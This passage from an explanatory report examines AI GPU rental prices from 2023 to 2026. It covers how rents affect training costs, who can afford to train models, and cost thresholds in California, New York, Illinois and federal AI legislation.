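By spring 2026 the critics' case looked weaker, at least for the H100. Some customers had renewed H100s at their original rates, which they would not have done if the chips were becoming worthless. CoreWeave also signed contracts that run into 2029 for the A100, the H100's predecessor from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The article attributes the continued use of such chips to power constraints and older data centres. Patel and Nishball had dismissed as "utter nonsense" CoreWeave's 2023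 pitch to investors that GPUs would last eight years.

High rents during a shortage are still weak evidence of how well a chip will hold its value over its whole life. The critics were describing a market with plenty of newer chips, which were scarce for most of 2026. A better test may have begun in November, when rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's newest chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. It attributes the fall to new US export controls, which left a surplus of chips in the American market, and to weaker demand as financing costs rose and data-centre construction hit bottlenecks. Michael Burry, an investor who had accused the technology companies of stretching their depreciation periods, wrote that if the reports were right, the decline was only starting.

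Startups were also quietly looking for tenants for servers they had reserved, as others had after the 2023 rush, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s owned by SpaceX, according to a SemiAnalysis client note relayed in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. In the spring, by contrast, renewals had kept older chips off the market.

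Prices for the older chips had not clearly followed Blackwell's down by the end of the month. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows both H100 and H200 prices rising in the week to 28 November. SpaceX was asking about $5 an hour, from early 2027, for the H200s that Anthropic had given up. That was 23% below the going rate, but more than the $4.56 that Ornn had recorded for the H200 in September.

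## What did cheaper rental change about the cost of training and who could do it?

Cheaper rental cut the cost of a given training run by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, at one-year contract prices. The saving mattered most to people who rented a few GPUs for days or weeks, and much less to the largest developers, whose training runs grew far faster than the price fell.

### From arithmetic to dollars

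Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. Two steps turn FLOP into a cost:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the number of FLOP a chip could do each second if it never had to wait for data, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation here means the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

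The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in training. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs:

10²⁴ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 702,000 GPU-hours

A training run of about 700,000 GPU-hours costs $5.6 million at $8 per GPU-hour and $1.4 million at $2, a saving of $4.2 million. At the midpoints of the one-year contract range, the cost fell from $2.1 million in early 2023 ($3.05 per GPU-hour) to $1.2 million in October 2025 ($1.70). That saving is about $950,000, less than a quarter of the $4.2 million. By April 2026 the contract price had risen to $2.40, and the same run cost $1.7 million.

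Better engineering can cut the cost of training as much as lower rental prices can. A team that raises utilisation from 30% to 40% needs 25% fewer GPU-hours for the same work, a larger percentage drop than the average annual fall in contract prices.

The contract figures also hold only if the developer has a use for the GPUs all year. The example run takes 29 days on 1,024 H100s, but a one-year contract for them at $1.70 per GPU-hour costs $15.2 million, with about a quarter due up front. A company that needs the GPUs for only 29 days has to sublet them for the rest of the year or pay the on-demand price. The run costs $1.8 million at the October 2025 on-demand midpoint of $2.60, if a seller has 1,024 connected GPUs available.

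### DeepSeek-V3 and the assumed $2

The best-known training cost of these years depends on an assumed rental price. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that performed about as well as leading American ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training it at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text it could handle took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000.

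The assumption was reasonable for an H100, since one-year contracts cost $1.90 to $2.10 in that quarter. At the on-demand midpoint of $3.00, the same GPU-hours would have cost $8.4 million, and at $8 they would have cost $22.3 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made an independent estimate of the run based on the model's size. Its estimate was about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within roughly 10% of DeepSeek's count, but a cost of only $2.9 million. The dollar figures differ mainly because the paper used a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

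Other published training costs are also based on about $2 per GPU-hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, at about 1.376 million H100-hours and $2.75 million, or $2.00 an hour. It also lists one training stage of the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 at 258,048 H800-hours and $0.53 million, or about $2.05 an hour. These costs are GPU-hours multiplied by a round hourly rate, so they don't show what anyone paid.

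DeepSeek's total also leaves out staff, earlier research and the test runs that compared different designs and data. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final training run. If that held for DeepSeek, the GPU cost would be between $6.7 million and $22.3 million. Their range comes mostly from older models such as GPT-3, so it is only a rough guide. For the four models they studied most closely, pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost.

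Buying the machines would have cost much more than renting them for two months. The typical quote for an eight-GPU H100 server in October 2024 was $270,000, so 2,048 GPUs would have cost about $69 million, excluding networking between the servers.

### Cheaper GPU-hours and larger training runs

From early 2023 to October 2025, the one-year contract price fell by about 21% a year, or 44% over two and a half years. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most computation-heavy models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. *Trends in AI*, a page that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, the cost of a leading training run would grow between 9-fold and 23-fold in two and a half years.

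Both growth rates already include the effect of cheaper computing. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If training costs grow only 3.5-fold a year, the cost per FLOP must be falling by about 30% a year. This is faster than the H100's contract price fell, which makes sense because developers also move to newer chips that do more computation per dollar. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with most of the gain coming after mid-2024 as buyers switched to Blackwell.

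Better training methods reduced costs by much more than cheaper rental did. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same level of ability a year later with about a sixth of the computation. For a model that costs $1 million to train, the average fall in the contract price would cut the cost to $790,000 after a year, while better methods alone would cut it to about $167,000.

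The fall in short-term rental prices affected the largest developers even less, because few of them paid those prices. Cottier and colleagues calculated training costs both from cloud rental prices and from the cost of energy plus the value the hardware lost during training. The rental method gave costs about twice as high on average. They expected it to overstate the true cost because leading developers usually own their chips or have private deals with a cloud company.

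Their method for owned hardware shows why rents matter so little to an owner. They assume that a chip loses value at a rate of about 32% a year, based on how quickly newer chips improve, and charge each training run for the hours it uses. For one GPU's share of a $270,000 server, that gives:

$33,750 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $1.23 per GPU-hour

This figure is close to the $1.20 capital cost that Patel and Nishball worked out from loan payments. The calculation does not use the market rent. A fall in rents lowers what an owner could earn by renting out spare GPUs, but it doesn't change the price already paid for them. Similarly, a developer who agreed in 2023 to pay $4 an hour for three years was still paying $4 in 2025, when new customers were paying less than half that.

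Buying chips also takes far more money upfront than renting them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train by their hardware method, but that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire. Renting spares a smaller company that initial expense, even when renting costs more per hour.

Cheaper computing did not reduce what the leading laboratories spent. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

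### Who could afford to train

Most academics in one survey could not take advantage of lower rents because they had no budget for cloud computing. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 and found that 85% had no such budget. Most relied on their institution's own machines, typically using one to eight GPUs for a few days at a time, and only 10% had access to H100s. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing at three out of five or lower.

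The survey was small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, Slack channels and word of mouth. It also took place when on-demand H100s still cost about $3.90, so it cannot show whether more academics began renting as prices fell. But lower prices would not help academics with no cloud budget. Universities also had a reason to keep buying, since an eight-GPU server with the older A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one on AWS for five years cost about $650,000. AWS's price would have had to fall by more than two thirds to match, though the purchase price does not include electricity or staff.

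For a small research group with some money, the fall in rental prices could decide whether an experiment happened. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to train several published models on hardware that academics might have. A machine with four H100s, which cost $130,000 to buy, could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in eight days. The run takes 768 GPU-hours, which cost about $6,100 to rent at $8 per GPU-hour and $1,500 at $2. The largest Pythia model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, would take 32 days on eight H100s, which would cost about $49,000 to rent at $8 and $12,000 at $2.

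Software made a similar difference to the cost of training. With standard settings, Pythia-1B took 41 days to train on four A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues cut this to 18 days by trying combinations of known techniques for saving memory and speeding up calculations. This reduced GPU-hours by 56%, compared with the 44% fall in the contract price, and people who already had GPUs could do it even if they couldn't afford to rent more.

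Cheaper rental also helped people adapting open models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama whose further training for Southeast Asian languages took 63,360 H100-hours and 12,800 H200-hours. If both chips rented at the same hourly price, that training would cost about $232,000 at the midpoint of contract prices in early 2023 and $129,000 at the October 2025 midpoint. Smaller jobs fit on a single server, so renters could take the cheapest offer among marketplaces and neoclouds.

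It is less clear how many people began training models because of the lower price. Rental prices fell just as free open models were giving many startups a reason to stop training their own.

Teams that needed large clusters gained less. Eight H100s would take about ten years to finish the 10²⁴ FLOP example, so cheaper single servers don't help with a run of that size. Cheah also expected large clusters to stay more expensive per GPU than small ones. Academics often lacked the networking as well as the chips. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several servers.

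Some countries dealt with this by providing public machines. A Swiss respondent to the survey said a national initiative would soon provide H100s for all the country's universities, and Khandelwal and colleagues checked and found the number was 10,000. Apertus, an open language model from the same initiative, later took about 6 million GPU-hours to train on 4,096 H200s, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $12 million.

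Small renters then lost much of what they had gained. A research group with $100,000 could buy about 33,000 H100-hours from Lambda at its 2025 price of $2.99, but about 25,000 at the late 2026 price of $3.99. In the spring of 2026 it might have found none to rent, because on-demand GPUs had sold out. Customers who had signed long contracts in late 2025 kept their GPUs at the low price.

### Laws that depend on the cost of training

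Some lawmakers have used training costs to decide which AI models to regulate, so a change in rental prices could change which models a law covers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would have covered a model if training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at "the average market prices of cloud compute" when training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

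A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 100 times the size of the earlier example, so it needs about 70.2 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. It costs $562 million at $8 per GPU-hour and $140 million at $2. Below about $1.42 per GPU-hour, the run costs less than the bill's $100 million threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model.

The bill left developers to assess the average market price reasonably, without saying whether that meant list prices or contracts. In October 2025 the choice would have mattered a great deal:

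| H100 price in October 2025 | Per GPU-hour | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| AWS on-demand list price | $6.88 | $483 million |
| SemiAnalysis composite | $2.84 | $199 million |
| On-demand midpoint | $2.60 | $183 million |
| One-year contract midpoint | $1.70 | $119 million |
| Bottom of one-year contract range | $1.45 | $102 million |

All of these are above the limit, but the contract prices are close to it. At the contract midpoint and 50% utilisation, the run would cost about $95 million. The cost also depends on the type of chip. If a GB200 rented for $2.20, as in the example by Patel and colleagues, and did the same work for 56% less than an H100, the run would cost about $68 million. At $6.75, Ornn's September 2026 price for the closely related B200, it would cost around $210 million. Two developers could train equally powerful models a year apart, and the bill might cover only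 one of them. The $100 million limit would also have risen with inflation from 2026, exempting slightly more models.

A cost limit can spare developers with little money from expensive legal duties. But if the aim is to prevent catastrophic harm, cheaper GPUs seem like a poor reason for a model to fall outside the law.

New York adopted a similar test and then removed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The State Senate's bill text also combined 10²⁶ operations with a cost of $100 million, but it specified average *published* cloud prices in the United States. That suggests list prices, which are usually higher than what large customers pay, so the test would probably have covered more models than one based on contract prices.

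Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment dropped the cost test and kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, uses the same two thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

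Illinois passed a third law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes its thresholds as materially identical to those of the other two. A change in GPU rental prices therefore does not directly change which models any of the three laws cover.

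*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on federal proposals, points out that a law based only on revenue would miss a laboratory with plenty of investors' money but no sales. The three state laws partly avoid this problem because they place some duties on any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue.

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, set thresholds that combined a developer's revenue with its total spending on AI over three years. The second tier started at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, and a regulator could raise the thresholds later (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists it as one of three major frontier AI proposals in Congress in early December. A test of total spending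 would depend less on rental prices than the California bill did, because a developer that uses cheaper GPU-hours to train larger models may spend just as much.
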